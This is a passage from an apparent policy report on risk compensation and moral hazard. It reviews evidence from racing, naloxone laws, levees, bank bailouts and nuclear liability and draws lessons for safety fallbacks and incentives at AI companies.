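A taxi driver with better brakes can drive faster, finish trips sooner and collect more fares. Racing drivers have even more to gain from taking risks, which makes NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series, a good place to look for compensation. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the reduction in injuries. Pope and Tollison (2010) found that after NASCAR required a restraint that holds the driver's head and neck in a crash, serious injuries almost disappeared but accidents per race increased.

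The racing restraint is close to a pure fallback, and it shows why accident counts can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restraint prevents 90% of serious injuries in a crash and drivers respond by crashing 20% more often. The formula from the previous section gives an offset rate of about 2%. More cars would be wrecked, but far fewer drivers would be badly hurt. The extra crashes would matter more to anyone the restraint doesn't protect. A later section explains why racing drivers respond so strongly, using a model of how far safety concerns hold a driver back.

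Cyclists seem to respond much less to helmets. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether people who wear helmets ride more dangerously. Eighteen gave the idea no support, three had mixed results, and the only two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely than other cyclists. Careful people may be more likely to buy helmets, so this doesn't prove that helmets make people careful, but it is hard to reconcile with a large offset from riskier riding.

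Some public health researchers think the idea of risk compensation survives despite repeated evidence against it. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued in the *BMJ* in 2020 that belief in risk compensation was a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself, because it gives officials a reason to delay useful protection. The belief is easy to sustain because nearly everyone can remember taking a chance when they felt safe, and if a study finds no change in one behaviour, believers can say that people may have changed another. However, the critics go too far if they treat all protection alike. The taxi and racing results are evidence that some people do respond to protection, and a finding about bicycle commuters cannot refute those results.

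### Naloxone

Naloxone is a drug that reverses an opioid overdose if given quickly enough by injection or nasal spray. It is probably the closest of these cases to a fallback for AI failures, because it does nothing until the failure has happened. Its protection is far from complete, because a person who has passed out cannot take it and someone else has to be there with a dose.

Until recently, Americans needed a doctor's prescription to get naloxone. States then passed laws making it easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used the different dates of these laws to measure their effects, mainly in cities. Their title uses "moral hazard" loosely, because people who use more opioids when naloxone is nearby still bear most of the risk themselves. In this report's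 terms, their behavior is mostly risk compensation.

They reported that the laws led to 15% more opioid-related emergency room visits and 30% more opioid-related theft, while opioid deaths did not change on average. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%, and deaths from fentanyl, a particularly potent opioid, rose by 84%. Deaths also increased more in places with fewer treatment facilities. If naloxone would have saved lives had people's behavior not changed, the average result implies an offset rate of about 1, and the Midwestern result implies that the laws backfired.

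However, the increases could have come about in two ways. People might have taken more or stronger opioids because they felt safer. Or people who would have died might have survived and carried on as before, which would also lead to more emergency visits and theft. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Only the extra risk-taking belongs in the offset rate, because further emergencies among people the policy kept alive do not mean that it failed. The published version of the paper, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), reaches a milder conclusion. It gives naloxone "a clear and important role" in reducing harm, but suggests that it may do little about the death toll without complementary efforts.

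Rees and colleagues (2017), however, used yearly state data from 1999 to 2014 and found that the laws substantially reduced deaths. Doleac and Mukherjee preferred their own result because their data were monthly, covered smaller areas and included 2015, when many of the laws were new, and because they controlled for more of the other opioid policies. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, describes another study that found 14% fewer overdose deaths and no increase in opioid use.

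The most direct challenge is Alexeev's (2026) replication, *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*. He argues that the original paper's Google search data has no verifiable origin, that it misdates some of the laws, and that its statistical tests are invalid. *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, reports that Alexeev could not reproduce the original paper's crime figures from the public data, and that its emergency room data did not match the source in ten states. After correcting the problems he identified, he found that the laws neither increased nor reduced emergency admissions. If he is right, the main evidence for riskier drug use disappears, but his result on admissions doesn't show how many lives the laws saved.

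Another, simpler explanation for why deaths did not fall is that the early laws put very little naloxone into people's hands. Peet, Powell and Pacula studied pharmacy records before and after the 2016 release of Narcan, a nasal spray that untrained bystanders can use. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025), which summarises their work, reports that a law passed before the spray came out led to only 1.4 extra prescriptions filled per 100,000 residents each quarter, and deaths did not change. A law passed afterwards led to 12.7 extra, and deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids fell by 39%. That is about one death avoided for every 20 prescriptions, which seems high, so the true effect may be smaller.

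Doleac and Mukherjee studied the years before the naloxone spray was available. If little new naloxone reached people in those years, riskier behaviour had little benefit to cancel, and an offset rate calculated from deaths means very little. They could answer that pharmacies were not the main way people got naloxone. One programme in Baltimore, for example, went from distributing about 500 kits a year to more than 9,000 in 2016. But Maryland passed its law only in October 2015, so most of that increase came too late to explain their results.

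Studies that follow individual drug users avoid some of these problems. Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2022), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed seven studies with 2,578 participants who received naloxone to take home. Five of the studies measured heroin use, and none found an overall increase. Of the four that measured overdoses, three found no change and one found fewer emergency visits. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* found that people in its cohort injected no more often after the training and spent no more of their time using drugs alone.

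But these programmes also train people, which might make them more careful. The studies would also miss anyone who took more risks because a friend had naloxone. In interviews at US treatment programmes, some people described this kind of behaviour in themselves or their peers, including injecting heroin laced with fentanyl. Even so, *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* gives a good reason to expect little compensation. Naloxone causes sudden withdrawal, which people who use opioids hate, so they have a strong reason to avoid needing it even if they are sure it will work.

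The newest research suggests that the answer could change with the drug supply. Dowd (2024), in *Essays on the Economics of Increasing Public Naloxone Availability*, studied two large naloxone giveaways in Pennsylvania. Overdose deaths fell sharply after the first and rose after the second. Dowd attributes the change to dealers who, by then, were selling opioids mixed with xylazine, a tranquilliser that naloxone cannot reverse. This explains why the second giveaway saved fewer lives, but not by itself why deaths rose compared with other areas. Xylazine may have reached the areas where deaths rose first, or people there may have taken more risks because they trusted a remedy that no longer worked. The second possibility would be an example of the trusted but failing fallback described in the previous section.

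*Expanding Naloxone Accessibility* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which a moderate increase in access can lead to more deaths, while a larger one reduces them. One possible explanation is that people start to rely on naloxone before enough of it is available. With figures for the current US epidemic, the model still supports full access, though more potent opioids could change that.

### How large the offset was, and when to expect a large one

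Few of these researchers calculated an offset rate, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of their results.

| Measure | Source | Result | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car-safety rules | Peltzman | No fall in total deaths | About 1, but not all from worse driving |
| US car-safety rules | Crandall and Graham | Some offsetting, much smaller than the engineering benefit | Above 0, well below 1 |
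| US car-safety rules | Garbacz | Little or no sign of offsetting | Near 0 |
| Seat-belt laws | Cohen and Einav | Fewer deaths in cars, no significant change outside them | None detected, though up to about two thirds is possible |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Aschenbrenner and Biehl | About the same accident rate | About 1 |
| Head and neck restraints in racing | Pope and Tollison | Almost no serious injuries, more accidents | Near 0 for serious injuries |
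| Bicycle helmets | Esmaeilikia and colleagues | No support for riskier riding in 18 of 23 studies | Probably near 0 |
| Early naloxone laws | Doleac and Mukherjee | No net fall in deaths | About 1 if the disputed results hold |
| Naloxone laws after the nasal spray | Peet, Powell and Pacula | 39% fewer deaths from non-synthetic opioids | Below 1 |
| Take-home naloxone | Tse and colleagues | No increase in drug use | None detected |

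People can respond only to protection they know about. A taxi driver feels the difference that anti-lock brakes make, but may never think about a steering column that absorbs energy. In a survey in *Early estimates of awareness and uptake of over-the-counter naloxone*, more than 60% of respondents did not know that they could buy naloxone without a prescription, but more than 70% of those who thought themselves very likely to overdose did know. The people most able to change the risk may therefore know about the protection even if the general public does not.

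People also need something to gain from taking extra risk. Racing drivers gain places and taxi drivers gain fares, but a cyclist in a helmet saves perhaps a minute on the way to work. HIV treatment may have had a larger effect on behavior because it made infection much less deadly, which removed a serious reason to be cautious. Doleac and Mukherjee cite Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006), who found that treatment more than doubled HIV-positive people's number of sexual partners.

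How quickly people can adjust also matters. Henderson was once driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his young daughter asked to unbuckle her belt to reach a book. He let her, but slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. A driver can make that adjustment in seconds, whereas people who feel safer behind a flood defence may take decades to build more houses there. A short study would detect the change in driving but miss most of the building.

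These conditions make a large offset more likely but do not guarantee one. Drivers know that they are wearing a seat belt, can save time by speeding and can speed up immediately, yet the best studies detect little or no compensation. Drivers may have enough other reasons to be careful, such as fines, repair bills and their passengers' safety.

An AI company that builds its own fallback would know about it, could profit from deploying a more powerful system, and could deploy one fairly quickly. In these respects it resembles a racing team more than a commuter. But racing drivers bear much of the harm from their own crashes, while most of the harm from an AI company's failures would fall on others.

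## Levees: more people in harm's way and fewer small warnings

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. If the failure is a flooded town, the levee counts as prevention because it makes flooding less likely. If the failure is a dangerously high river, the levee is a fallback that works completely up to a certain height and barely at all above it. A family that moves in behind a levee adds a house to the damage when water gets through, but doesn't make the river rise more often. People's response to a levee therefore mainly affects how severe a flood is, unlike reckless driving, which makes crashes more likely.

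### From frequent floods to a rare disaster

A riverside town without a levee may flood every few years, so people know which streets go under and keep little of value there. A levee stops these frequent floods. The land behind it now looks much like any other land, so developers build on it. Over time, fewer residents have ever seen a flood, and they stop preparing for one. When the river eventually rises above the levee, the water reaches far more property than it would have before the levee was built.

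Tobin named this the *levee effect* in 1995. Burby's broader 2006 term, the *safe development paradox*, covers any government measure that makes a dangerous place seem safe enough to build on, including building codes and insurance.

Researchers usually trace the idea to the American geographer Gilbert White, who wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that "flood losses are largely acts of man", because people had moved into the natural paths of rivers. He also pointed out that water that tops a levee causes the maximum loss, whereas reservoirs and enlarged channels still prevent part of the damage in a flood too big for them.

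A history by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers credits White with showing that flood-control structures can increase damage by drawing people onto land that seems safe. But White himself thought that levees "apparently do not cause major changes in land use in urban areas". He did suspect that reservoirs and channel works encouraged enough building to raise average losses, though he called the evidence for this "meager".

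### A worked example

Suppose a town has £100 million of property. Each year it has a 10% chance of a moderate flood, which destroys a tenth of the property, and a 1% chance of an extreme flood, which destroys half. The expected damage is £1 million a year from moderate floods and £0.5 million from extreme ones. The town then builds a levee that stops all moderate floods but no extreme ones.

| Stage | Property | Share destroyed by an extreme flood | Loss in an extreme flood | Expected damage per year |
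|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levee | £100m | 50% | £50m | £1.5m |
| Levee just finished | £100m | 50% | £50m | £0.5m |
| More building | £200m | 50% | £100m | £1m |
| Loss of experience as well | £200m | 75% | £150m | £1.5m |
| Still more building | £300m | 75% | £225m | £2.25m |

Two mechanisms can offset a levee's benefit, and *Hess opinions*, a research agenda on the unintended consequences of flood protection, also distinguishes them. New building increases the value of property behind the levee, and loss of experience with floods increases the share of that property a flood destroys. People who have never seen a flood may keep valuables in the basement or leave the car in the street. Property would have to triple to cancel the levee's benefit if building were the only response, but would only have to double if residents also lost their experience of floods.

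In the last row, the average house loses 0.75% of its value to floods each year, down from 1.5% before the levee. The town's total damage is higher only because the town has three times as much property. A family that bears its own losses could reasonably decide that living near the river is worth losing 0.75% of its house's value each year.

But the people who decide to build often don't bear the losses. A developer can sell the houses and leave, and White complained that public relief gave the same help to "the foolhardy" as to people with good reason to live on a floodplain. The damage also now comes all at once, and a town that could cope with losing £10 million about once a decade might not recover from losing £225 million in one night.

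### Building behind levees

There is good evidence that people build more behind levees. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared changes in house-building in areas that got new levees with changes in areas without levee protection. The new levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but shrank over time.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* makes a broader comparison, using thousands of US levee systems and about 70 years of land-cover data. After levees were built, urban growth accelerated more on the protected floodplains than in the surrounding areas, especially in the central and western states. The researchers see this as a clear shift in how people perceived floodplains, but land-cover data doesn't measure beliefs. Protected land is safer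 in most years, so people might build on it even if they fully understood the remaining risk.

A 50% increase in building can also leave most of a levee's benefit intact. Suppose property in the example town would have grown by 1% a year without the levee and grows by 1.5% a year with it. After 40 years, the town has about 22% more property than it would have had without the levee, which cancels only 11% of the levee's benefit. If the town would have grown by 4% a year without the levee, the same 50% increase leaves it with more than twice as much property as it would otherwise have had and cancels 57% of the benefit. The 11% and 57% figures may be too high because they assume that the increase in building never fades.

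Some of this growth might have happened without the levees. White reports that federal engineers recommended flood protection where the expected benefits seemed to exceed the costs, which would tend to favor places with valuable property or good prospects. Georgic and Klaiber's method removes lasting differences between places, but if a boom was about to start and helped to justify the levee, the growth could still look like the levee's effect. On the Po in Italy, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2015) found more building on protected floodplains but could not establish that the levees caused it.

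This can reverse the verdict on a levee. In the last row of the table, expected damage is £2.25 million a year, compared with £1.5 million before the levee, which looks like an offset rate of 1.75. But suppose the town would have doubled in size even without the levee. Its expected damage would then have been £3 million a year, so the levee still saves £0.75 million. The predicted saving for a town of that size was £2 million, so the true offset rate is about 0.63, which means the levee lost much of its benefit but still left the town better off.

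### Losing the memory of floods

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built a model of how a town and its river affect each other. It links the damage from each flood, the size of the town, its distance from the river, the height of its levees and the residents' awareness of flood risk. Awareness, M, jumps after a flood and then fades:

yearly change in M = −0.05 × M

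At this rate, awareness halves about every 14 years. Residents would keep about 60% of their awareness after 10 years without a flood, but less than 1% after 100 years. In the model's main runs, raising the levees after a flood also halves the jump in awareness that the flood causes, because the work reassures people.

The researchers simulated 2,000 years in an imaginary village, WetTown. When levees were moderately expensive, the town could first afford them around year 700. From then on it had fewer small floods but occasional catastrophes. The catastrophes happened partly because residents moved closer to the river as their awareness of floods faded, and partly because levees confine a river and raise its high water.

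Whether levees made the town richer depended on how quickly they wore down. When levees lost half their height in 200 years, the town with the cheapest levees grew least. When they lost only 5%, that town grew most, even though its rare floods were more destructive. The model can therefore produce both a levee effect and a net gain from levees.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues call their model an "educated hypothesis". They assumed that people forget floods, so the simulations cannot be evidence that people forget. They also assumed that awareness grows only right after a flood, based partly on a survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas. In that survey, 90% named experience of flooding as the main reason they were aware of the risk, and only 5% mentioned official information.

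The researchers also give the example of Occhiobello, a town on the Po whose population grew as its levees got higher. In 1951 a levee failed and the flood sharply interrupted this growth, which resumed after the town got higher levees. A follow-up, *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015), compared simulated "technological" societies, which build levees, with "green" ones, which only move away from the river. The green societies tended to suffer less when floods became more frequent.

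Studies of households partly support the idea that people behind levees become less prepared. Gissing and colleagues (2018) and Richert and colleagues (2019) found that people in apparently protected areas took fewer precautions than people in unprotected flood-prone areas. López-Marrero (2010) and Fox-Rogers and colleagues (2016) found a false sense of safety even before the protection was complete. By one estimate, flood insurance take-up among American households falls by 20% after a levee is built.

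A household behind a levee can reasonably buy fewer sandbags, because it is less likely to flood. Its sense of security is false only if it prepares less than the remaining risk justifies, which can't be determined just by counting its sandbags.

Not everyone in a protected area forgets the danger. Starominski-Uehara (2021) interviewed people living below a dam in Brisbane, Australia, who remembered earlier disasters, did not feel safe and kept taking precautions. Dufty and colleagues (2022) studied another protected area where people thought the risk was low, but found no drop in insurance or emergency planning.

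The two mechanisms could reinforce each other. Haer, Husby and colleagues explored this for the European Union in *The safe development paradox* (2020), using a simulation of many individual decision-makers. They were concerned that public flood protection concentrates people and businesses on protected land while giving households less reason to protect their own homes. Simulations like this can show what could happen, but they do not measure how much Europeans have built behind dikes.

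### Whether levees increase the damage overall

Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox. They judged that 69.6% presented conclusive evidence of one or the other, and only 5.4% found it absent or reduced. An earlier round of the review covered 40 studies up to the end of 2023. Three quarters supported the idea, and only the Brisbane study contradicted it.

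These findings don't mean that about 70% of levees backfire. The reviewers searched for studies of these effects, and researchers are more likely to study them where something seems to have gone wrong. The reviewers also accepted increased building or reduced preparedness as evidence, even if a study didn't compare total damage with and without the levee. In the earlier round, only nine of the 40 studies presented evidence of greater damage in rare floods.

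Fusinato and colleagues found that 42.9% of the studies, and 68.8% of those from 2024 and 2025, measured only exposure, meaning the people and property in the water's path. They argue that growth behind a levee cannot by itself confirm the paradox, since the residents may still be well prepared.

Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found that rare floods did more harm in protected areas than in unprotected ones. A fair assessment of the levees must also count the smaller floods that never reached the protected areas.

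UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* summarises a study of the Mississippi River system, which found that levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year in the district studied but raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them. A levee can raise the risk even if nobody changes their behaviour, for example by trapping water after a flood has topped it.

Levees can also harm people outside them. White describes neighbouring districts on the Illinois and Yazoo rivers that built levees in competition, which narrowed the channel and raised flood levels by several feet. By one estimate based on US house prices, this kind of spillover lowers the value of affected homes by 1%, and the gain to protected homes doesn't cover the cost of construction.

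Based on these studies, levees very likely lead to more building behind them and fairly often reduce people's preparedness for floods. There is much less evidence that levees increase total expected damage, because showing this requires estimating what would have happened without them.

### Zoning, insurance and more room for rivers

If new building causes the problem, restricting it is the obvious remedy. White described several early attempts. In 1935, Washington State authorized an official to create flood-control zones and require building permits in them. By May 1940, the state had 14 zones and had issued more than 100 permits, and nobody had appealed to the courts.

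But most early state rules were meant to keep river channels clear, not to keep houses off the floodplain. New Jersey generally planned for floods expected every 15 to 25 years, so people could build without restriction on a lot of land that flooded less often. In 1940 and 1941, the Army's Chief of Engineers proposed giving some towns federal flood protection only if they stopped further encroachment on their river channels. When White wrote, Congress had not adopted any of these conditions.

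Officials often later relaxed building rules behind levees. Burby, and Stevens and colleagues (2010), found places where the law did not require owners in levee-protected areas to raise their houses above flood level. Malecha and colleagues (2021) found that district and municipal plans allowed more development in hazardous areas than regional or state plans did. One would expect this if a local council gains from new houses while taxpayers elsewhere help pay for flood damage.

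Zoning also requires a line on a map, and people may assume that land outside the line is safe. In the US, regulators use zones drawn by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, including one for land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. At 1% a year, a house has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. A house just outside the zone, at 0.9% a year, has a 24% chance but may not be covered by the zone's rules. *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, reports research at North Carolina State University suggesting that these classifications may create a false sense of security and encourage building in flood-prone areas.

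Public ownership can give firmer control than zoning. White admired the Miami Conservancy District in Ohio, which owned the land where its reservoirs stored floodwater and rented that land to farmers. The farmers put permanent buildings above the highest possible water level and paid rent only in years when the land stayed dry enough to farm. The district could use the land without adding much that a flood would destroy.

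White also saw promise in a national flood insurance scheme. He thought premiums that reflected the hazard would remind owners of it and encourage those who gained little from being on the floodplain to leave. Private insurers had already tried and failed to provide flood cover. Floods in the 1890s wiped out the first American companies to offer it, and a flood in 1899 destroyed an insurer's head office in Cairo, Illinois. Rumsey (2010), in *Beyond bigger and better*, sees the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 as a sign that White's ideas had gained acceptance in federal policy.

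US law now requires many mortgage-holders in high-risk zones to buy flood insurance. But land behind a levee that meets the federal standard generally falls outside those zones, so the requirement can end when the levee is built. This could explain part of the 20% fall in insurance take-up, even if residents are as worried about flooding as before. People who drop their insurance also lose a possible reminder of the remaining risk.

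The evidence on whether insurance discourages risky building is mixed. Burby found that insurance could make hazardous land seem safe to build on, as did Cutter and colleagues (2018), but Richert and colleagues found no such effect. Compulsory insurance has therefore not been fairly tested as a remedy for the levee effect.

In parts of California and the Netherlands, authorities have removed or lowered levees so that rivers can spread over their floodplains again. They accept more frequent flooding of some land in return for less severe floods elsewhere. This can be politically difficult once people live or farm on that land. In 1941, organised opposition from landowners in the Tensas Basin, on the lower Mississippi, led the government to replace a planned floodway with more levees and a straighter river.

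A fallback that contains small AI failures could have both effects. If software reliably reversed AI agents' minor mistakes, hospitals and banks might depend more on the agents and lose more in a failure too large to reverse. People would also see fewer of the incidents that prompt prevention, such as those that led AI companies to pause some of their work in 2026. Some people would rather have small failures early for this reason, and a later section examines their argument. Unlike a town that never floods, a developer can record and publish every failure that its fallback contains. But publishing these records might not be enough if people learn about AI risk as they learn about floods, since so few respondents to the flood survey said that official information had made them aware of the danger.

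## Bailouts, insurance and liability limits: when someone else bears the loss

A bank that expects a government rescue is better protected than a family behind a levee, which still pays for some of the damage if it floods. The bank's owners keep the profit when a risky loan pays off, and taxpayers cover much of the loss when it doesn't. This is moral hazard in the strict sense, and lawmakers have recently had to decide how much of the same protection to give AI companies.

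### Why an expected rescue changes a bank's choices

A bank lends mostly other people's money. If its loans go bad, its owners can lose only what they put in, and depositors and other lenders bear the rest, called the tail loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owners put in 10, borrow 90, and choose between two sets of loans. The safe loans bring in 104 for certain, while the risky ones have an 80% chance of bringing in 110 and a 20% chance of bringing in 70. To keep the sums simple, the lenders want only to get their 90 back on average.

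| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Average the loans bring in | 104 | 102 |
| Owners' average share, no guarantee | 14 | 12 |
| Owners' average share, with a guarantee | 14 | 16 |
| Taxpayers' average cost, with a guarantee | 0 | 4 |

Without a guarantee, people who lend to the risky bank know that one time in five they will get back only 70. They therefore ask for 95 in a good year, because 80% of 95 plus 20% of 70 is 90. That leaves the owners 15 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or 12 on average, so they prefer the safe loans.

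If the government promises to make up any shortfall on the 90, the lenders ask for 90 whatever the bank does with the money. With the risky loans, the owners keep 20 in a good year and average 16 over good and bad years, so they switch to those loans. On average, the owners gain 2 and taxpayers lose 4. The other 2 is lost because the risky loans return less on average.

The guarantee encourages risky loans by removing the lenders' reason to watch the owners. Even without a guarantee, the owners would like to promise safe loans, borrow at 90 and then quietly make risky ones, but lenders have a reason to watch for this. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, also describes how creditors who expect a bailout monitor the bank less and demand less extra interest for risk. If the lenders could never tell the two sets of loans apart, they would assume the worst and ask for 95 from everyone, and the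 owners would choose the risky loans with or without a guarantee. A guarantee therefore makes the most difference where lenders were monitoring reasonably well.

### Banks with and without guarantees

Governments rescue banks that are in trouble, so rescued banks would look risky even if rescues had no effect on anyone's behaviour. To get around this problem, Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used regional politics in Germany, which helped explain which banks were rescued but not how much risk they took. In their model, as they describe it in a presentation, a bank first chooses its risk based on how likely it thinks a rescue is, and the regulator decides whether to step in only after the bank is in distress.

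A study of German banks from 1995 to 2006 estimated that a rise of two standard deviations in bailout expectations (a large difference for these banks) increased the probability of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%, a relative increase of about 42%.

This is a big response, but by the break-even rule, 42% more failures would cancel the benefit of a rescue policy only if rescues reduced the harm of each failure by less than about 30%. A policy that halved the harm of each failure would lose about 42% of its benefit, and one that removed 90% of the harm would lose about 5%. Dam and Koetter did not measure how much harm rescues prevent. A rescue that only shifts the loss to taxpayers prevents none, so any extra failures it causes increase the total harm.

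In 2001, after a lawsuit, Germany's savings banks lost their government guarantees. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared them with German banks that had never had the guarantee, using data from 1996 to 2006. Unlike the other banks, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. Investors had evidently been counting on the guarantee, because they demanded higher interest on the savings banks' bonds right after the removal was announced, while the interest on the other banks' bonds did not change.

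An early draft of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* reports that the average loan shrank by 17.2% and the average borrower's Z-score, which is higher for firms further from default, rose by 7.5%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest. Some of the firms that lost their credit may have been good risks, so the extra safety probably also did some harm.

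The American evidence concerns banks that had just received help. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) studied the Troubled Asset Relief Program, part of a rescue that by their count covered more than 700 firms. They collected the banks' applications by hand, so they could study banks the government turned down as well as those it approved. They also controlled for demand for loans and borrowers' creditworthiness.

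After getting government money, banks made riskier loans and moved into riskier securities. They did this mostly within the same asset class, where assets of different risk can get the same treatment under the capital rules. Two mortgages, for example, can count as equally risky even if one borrower is much more likely to stop paying. The aided banks therefore looked safer by the official ratios while their volatility rose. Slides for an early version of *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* show that the average beta of aided banks, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. Those years were unusual for every bank, so the comparison with rejected applicants is better evidence than the beta alone. Risk rose more at banks with weak governance, such as those where the same person was chief executive and chairman.

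Del Viva and colleagues studied a longer period, 1980 to 2014, and also found that bailouts encourage the rescued banks to take risks, according to a summary in Esade's *Risky business*.

Deposit insurance is harder to classify. It pays depositors after a bank fails, but it should also prevent some failures, because depositors who trust it have no reason to rush to withdraw their money when a bank looks shaky. Such a rush can bring down an otherwise sound bank. Even so, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely across 61 countries between 1980 and 1997.

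The effect was stronger where the scheme covered more, where the government rather than the private sector ran it, where governments had deregulated interest rates, and where institutions were weak. Governments that see trouble coming may be quicker to insure deposits, which would make the insurance look responsible for crises it did not cause. But that makes it harder to explain why the effect was stronger where institutions were weak. Moral hazard explains this easily, since good supervisors can monitor banks when insured depositors no longer do.

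### When a rescue makes a bank more careful

The owners in the example considered only one year of profits. A bank that survives also earns profits in later years, which its owners lose if it fails. Suppose they value these future profits at V, and the guarantee protects the lenders but does not stop the owners from losing the bank. The safe loans are then worth 14 + V to the owners, and the risky loans are worth 16 + 0.8V, because the bank has only an 80% chance of surviving if it makes them. The owners prefer the safe loans if V is above 10.

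A rescue policy can raise V, the value to a bank of its future profits. In *Bank Bailouts* (1999 working paper, final version 2003), Levy Yeyati and Cordella modeled a central bank that promises in advance to rescue banks only in particular circumstances, such as a severe economic shock. A careful bank is then more likely to survive to collect its future profits, so it has more to lose by gambling. In their model, this "value effect" outweighs the moral hazard.

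In the example, suppose recessions cause so many careful banks to fail that the owners estimate V at only 6. They choose the risky loans, which are worth 20.8 to them, over the safe ones, which are worth 20. If the government promises to rescue banks in recessions and V rises to 20, the safe loans are worth 34 and the risky ones 32, so the owners switch back to the safe loans. The promise works because it doesn't cover failures caused by the bank's own bad loans.

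Governments would struggle to keep to that distinction. Bad loans tend to go wrong in recessions, and a finance minister has little time during a panic to find out whether the loans or the recession sank the bank. There is also a theoretical objection, because Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez found that guarantees unequivocally lead a bank to borrow more and take more risk when it can choose how much of its own money to put in.

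The argument in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell’Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) is easier to apply outside banking. A bank's success depends both on its own effort and on whether other banks bring it down, so its effort is partly wasted if a reckless competitor can ruin everybody. A bailout that shields a bank from other banks' failures therefore gives it more reason to be prudent. This matters most when failures spread easily and the bailout gives the owners little profit.

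The best evidence for a value effect comes from the same German reform that made the savings banks more careful. The reform also removed guarantees from the Landesbanken, large regional banks linked to the German states. According to *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (2014), these banks began lending to riskier borrowers after 2001, especially the Landesbanken that expected to lose most of their franchise value (the value of staying in business). The Landesbanken also took on more exposure to asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt secured on loans.

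The value effect predicts this, but there is another explanation. The Landesbanken could keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005. A bank that knows its cheap funding is about to end has a strong incentive to borrow as much as it can and invest the money profitably, and the banks with the most franchise value to lose may also have had the most to gain from doing so. If so, the last years of the guarantee caused the risk-taking. Either way, how a government withdraws protection seems to matter, as well as whether it does.

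A value effect could also occur among AI developers. If one company's disaster would lead governments to shut down the whole industry, even a careful company could lose its future business. A fallback that kept its rivals' failures small would make that future more secure, so the company would have more to lose by taking risks itself. But this helps only with companies that expect a future worth protecting. A company that will run out of money next year unless it releases something better has less to protect, and is closer to the bank with a V of 6.

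### Capital, deductibles and losses for owners

The usual remedies put some of the loss back on people who can affect the risk. Capital requirements do this by making owners use more of their own money. In the one-year example, the owners put in 10, and the guarantee made the risky loans better for them by 2. If they had to put in 25 and could borrow only 75, the safe loans would leave them with 29 and the risky ones with 28, even with a full guarantee.

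Such a rule works only as well as it measures risk. The banks that Duchin and Sosyura studied improved their official ratios while becoming riskier, because the rules treated loans with different risks alike. An insurer that set AI developers' premiums by a fixed list of safety tests could have a similar problem if a developer learned to pass the tests without becoming safer.

A deductible can have the same effect. In the example, a failed bank's lenders are 20 short. If the guarantee made them bear the first 10 of that loss, they would ask for a repayment of 92.5 in a good year, and the owners would get 14 from either set of loans. If the lenders had to bear more than 10, the owners would prefer the safe loans. Bank deposit schemes similarly cap cover, so that large depositors have a reason to check how risky their bank is while small savers don't need to.

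Large depositors who question a bank's safety may also rush to withdraw their money. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, most deposits were above the $250,000 limit for US deposit insurance, and customers tried to withdraw tens of billions of dollars within two days. Regulators closed the bank and then protected all its depositors, including those above the limit. The limit had helped cause the run, and waiving it when it was supposed to apply must have encouraged large depositors at other banks to expect the same protection.

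However, the regulators did not protect the bank's shareholders. This is probably the most useful of the remedies, because it protects the service without protecting the people who chose the risk. A government can keep payments moving, which stops the harm from spreading, while the owners lose their shares, some lenders have their loans turned into shares, and the managers lose their jobs. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski similarly would rather make bailouts effective and unrewarding than make them difficult. For an AI company, this would mean maintaining the software that a hospital depends on without covering the investors' losses.

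### Nuclear liability as a model for AI

A judgment-proof AI developer, one that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, is in effect already insured for free by the people it might injure. The US nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. A bad accident could cost far more than any electricity company was worth, and insurers would cover only a fraction of it, so companies were reluctant to build reactors.

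The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to buy $60 million of insurance, the most that private insurers would then sell. The government added up to $500 million, and the Act capped total liability at the two amounts combined.

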